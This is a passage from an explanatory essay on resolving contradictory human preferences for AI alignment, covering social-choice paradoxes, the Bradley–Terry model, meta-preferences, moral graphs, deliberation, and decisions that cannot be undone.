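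A group can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the conditions. It could vote only on the two separate wishes and let those results decide whether to have both, but this would override the two people who reject having both.

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that the problem doesn't arise if people can be lined up in a row so that, for each claim, all who accept it are on one side and all who reject it are on the other. The three voters can't be lined up this way. Each of them disagrees with the other two on one claim, so all three would have to stand at an end of the row, which has only two ends. If voter 3 instead rejected both wishes, the order 1, 2, 3 would work, and the majority would share the view of voter 2 in the middle.

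Majority preferences can also form a cycle when people rank options, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. If the three rows of Bo's table were three people instead of three values, majorities would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Treating contradictions as noise

If each person has a stable view but sometimes misreports it, the simplest remedy is to ask several times and take the most common answer. If people are wrong 14% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong only about 5% of the time. But asking three times takes three times as long, and if someone answers at random, the majority of their three answers is still random.

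For choices between pairs, the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score s:

P(A over B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

If options A and B have equal scores, the person chooses each half the time. The further A's score is above B's, the closer the probability of choosing A gets to 100%.

Say Bo compares each pair of futures ten times. He chooses A over B eight times, B over C seven times and C over A six times. When every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores reproduce each option's total number of wins. A has 8 + 4 = 12 wins out of 20, while B and C have 9 each. B and C therefore get the same score, which we can set to 0. A's score must give it a 60% chance of beating either one, so it is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

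| | Bo's choices | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The model ranks A first, although Bo usually chose C over A. Any set of scores would conflict with some of Bo's usual choices, because scores always form an order. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, the model assumes that preferences don't go in circles. If Bo's choices followed the model, misses this large would occur only about one time in forty, so an analyst who checked the fit would notice the problem. If Bo had answered only once per pair, all three scores would be equal and Bo would look indifferent.

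AI researchers often use a more general version of this model, with an extra number for how reliably a person picks the better option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also make systematic errors, such as misjudging small probabilities, which don't cancel out when the question is repeated. They cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that, without further assumptions, a researcher who sees only people's choices can't rule out that they consistently choose what they want least.

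### Showing people the conflict

Researchers could also show people their conflicting answers and let them choose between them, which assumes that people can resolve a conflict once they see it. Asking them to confirm each answer isn't enough. Participants in the larger kidney experiment saw a confirmation window after every choice, but they went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time, even on the divisive pairs where they later gave different answers.

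The way an interviewer points out a contradiction can also affect how the person resolves it. If Bo has chosen A over B, B over C and C over A, reversing any one of these choices removes the contradiction, but each reversal produces a different winner. An interviewer who asks him to reconsider only C over A is steering him towards A, so Bo should see all three choices together, in random order. He may still change one just to finish the interview. Asking him again a month later, without reminding him of his answers, would show whether he meant the change.

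### Letting people's views about their views decide

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed using people's own opinions about which of their preferences should count. He starts with all the judgements a person makes that one thing is better than another, except those made under abnormal influences such as drugs. He weights each judgement by how strongly the person holds it, then adds them up. A wish to be less envious, for example, can reduce the weight of preferences based on envy. Strong enough wishes of this kind can also change the method of combining preferences.

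Bo might oppose ending ageing with a strength of 3 because it is unnatural, and favour it with a strength of 2 because he wants more time with his family, for a total of −1. But he also thinks that he defers too much to what is natural. If that belief halves the first weight, the total becomes 0.5 and he counts as a supporter. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, the total is −0.25 and he remains an opponent. Armstrong accepts that some of these choices are arbitrary, since he is looking for an adequate summary of a person's preferences and doesn't think a single best one exists.

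For preferences about what kind of person to be, he would use a rule closer to taking the lowest score, so that a gain on one preference couldn't make up for a severe loss on another.

The method assumes that people's views about their own preferences are a better guide than the preferences themselves. But someone raised to regard doubt as a weakness might want all their doubts ignored. Armstrong would give such views less weight when the person holding them is confident but ignorant, which means somebody else has to judge when that is the case.

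### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, looked for the values behind people's conflicting opinions. They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans, who each chose one of three difficult questions that a user might put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl asks for advice because she is considering an abortion. The process had four steps:

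1. GPT-4, which far stronger models have since replaced, interviewed each person about what a chatbot should consider in its reply. When people answered with slogans, it asked about choices they had made in their own lives.
2. It summarised what mattered to the person as a "values card".
3. It wrote stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's, and participants said whether the character had become wiser.
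4. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, for that type of situation.

The result, called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values using PageRank, an algorithm developed for web search. It gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often, rose in this ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89% considered its position fair.

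Some conflicts disappeared because the two values applied in different situations, or because people agreed that a third value balanced them. The researchers left out the conflicts they couldn't resolve, which they estimated at about 4%. They also found one small circle of values, each judged wiser than the last, and ignored its arrows. They say their process can't resolve such circles, and suggest voting or separate AI models for people who disagree. There may be many more circles, because 100 arrows cover less than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of values.

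The method also relies on stories that GPT-4 wrote to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. GPT-4 might have written an equally convincing story about the opposite change. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half of the participants to each version. If both groups saw a gain in wisdom, the arrow would reflect only the storytelling.

Values cards come from choices people have made, and nobody has yet had to choose whether to end ageing. Klingefjord and colleagues warn that the graph may give poor guidance in situations very different from any humans have faced. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later proposed a wider family of such methods, which they describe as still mostly theoretical.

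### Deliberating first

Deliberation can make circular majorities less likely without making people agree. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of energy policy. Coal is cheap and dirty, gas costs more and is cleaner, and wind costs the most and is cleanest. If everyone sees the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it, so nobody ranks gas last. These preferences are called single-peaked. They can't produce a circular majority, and the winner is the favourite of the person in the middle.

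If three people rank three futures A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the majority preferences form a circle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. When the futures are put in the order A, B, C, only the third person ranks the middle one, B, last. If discussion leads that person to rank them C-B-A instead, B wins without anyone changing their favourite, because two of the three people now prefer B to A and two prefer B to C.

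Using data from several deliberative polls, List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single order of the options. This share rose after deliberation, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have learned more. Deliberation did not generally increase agreement on what to do.

Some participants may have copied the rankings of politicians they trust, which would have the same effect. The remedy also depends on reducing a question to one main trade-off. Choices about the far future involve health, freedom, nature, equality and the interests of people not yet born, and a discussion that reduced all this to a single scale might leave something out.

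### Keeping the conflict on record

The will matrix could instead keep every answer with its date, as with the ratings from before and after deliberation. If it kept only an average, someone like Bo who supports an item seven times out of ten would get 0.4, which looks like steady, mild support. If it kept all the answers, analysts could report which conclusions hold whichever answer is used, as they can with blank cells.

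This avoids inventing a view that Bo doesn't have, but it assumes that whoever uses the table can wait or choose something that the conflict doesn't affect. A government that must decide this year whether to fund research on ageing can do neither, because refusing to fund it is also a decision.

### Ends and means in the same table

All these remedies work better if we know what caused the conflict, and a plain will matrix often doesn't contain that information. It lists things people want for their own sake alongside things they want only as a means. Konya and colleagues give the example of a person who opposes nuclear reactors because they believe that reactors cause cancer, and who ultimately wants nobody to die a slow and painful death. In this extended version, three people share that goal:

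| | Nobody dies slowly and painfully | Nuclear reactors exist |
|---|---|---|
| Amina | 1 | −1 |
| Bo | 1 | 1 |
| Eli | 1 | −1 |

Amina thinks reactors cause cancer. Bo thinks they save lives by replacing coal. Eli agrees with Bo about the health effects but doesn't want to leave radioactive waste to later generations. A good medical study could settle the disagreement between Amina and Bo, but not the one between Eli and Bo. But Amina and Eli have identical rows, so an analyst would see the same conflicting wishes in both cases.

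The three voters' contradiction could have a similar cause. Voters 2 and 3 may reject the combination of endless youth and unrestricted births only because they expect overcrowding. If they came to believe there would be room for everyone, both might accept it, and the majority's answers would no longer contradict each other.

A list that includes both a goal and a means to it can also count one wish twice, as a list that includes a wish and its paraphrase does. If Bo wants reactors only because they would prevent painful deaths, a future with reactors and no such deaths gets two points from him for one wish.

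Konya and colleagues suggest that a network with arrows from means to ends may eventually have to replace the plain table. Filling it in would take a lot of work, because 200 items allow 39,800 possible arrows for each person. Researchers could focus on the items people disagree about and ask, for example, "Would you still oppose reactors if they did not cause cancer?" Amina would say no and Eli would say yes. This assumes people know their own reasons, but some may invent one when asked.

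Opposing groups can also debate the reasons for their views. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, one group ranks free speech above the removal of harmful posts because it cares about finding the truth, while another ranks removal higher because it cares about human dignity.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

Someone who in 2036 wanted machines to make all final decisions may no longer want that in 2046. If a government can reverse a decision, it can follow the latest answer. But if the machines can't be made to give the power back, the answer from 2036 binds everyone from then on.

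The latest answer isn't always the wisest, since values can drift as well as improve. Edelman and colleagues want records that distinguish drift from improvement, and give the rejection of slavery as an example of improvement. One could ask people whether they still endorse their new view once they know how they came to hold it. But people who had been thoroughly manipulated would still say yes, and so might people who have grown used to a world they can no longer change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear what it means for an AI system to be aligned with a person whose preferences change.

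Repeated polls can lead to a permanent decision by accident, even if public opinion doesn't change. If 48% of people want machines to have the final say, and a government polls a new random sample of 1,000 every year, each poll has about a 10% chance of showing a majority in favour. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such result is about two in three. If the first majority triggers an irreversible transfer of power, a stable minority will probably get its way. Requiring majorities in two consecutive years reduces the chance to about one in twelve.

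A longer waiting period would also give people time to reconsider, and it does little harm if the option remains available. But if a government waits ten years to make sure that people really want ageing to end, everyone who dies of old age in the meantime loses the option permanently.
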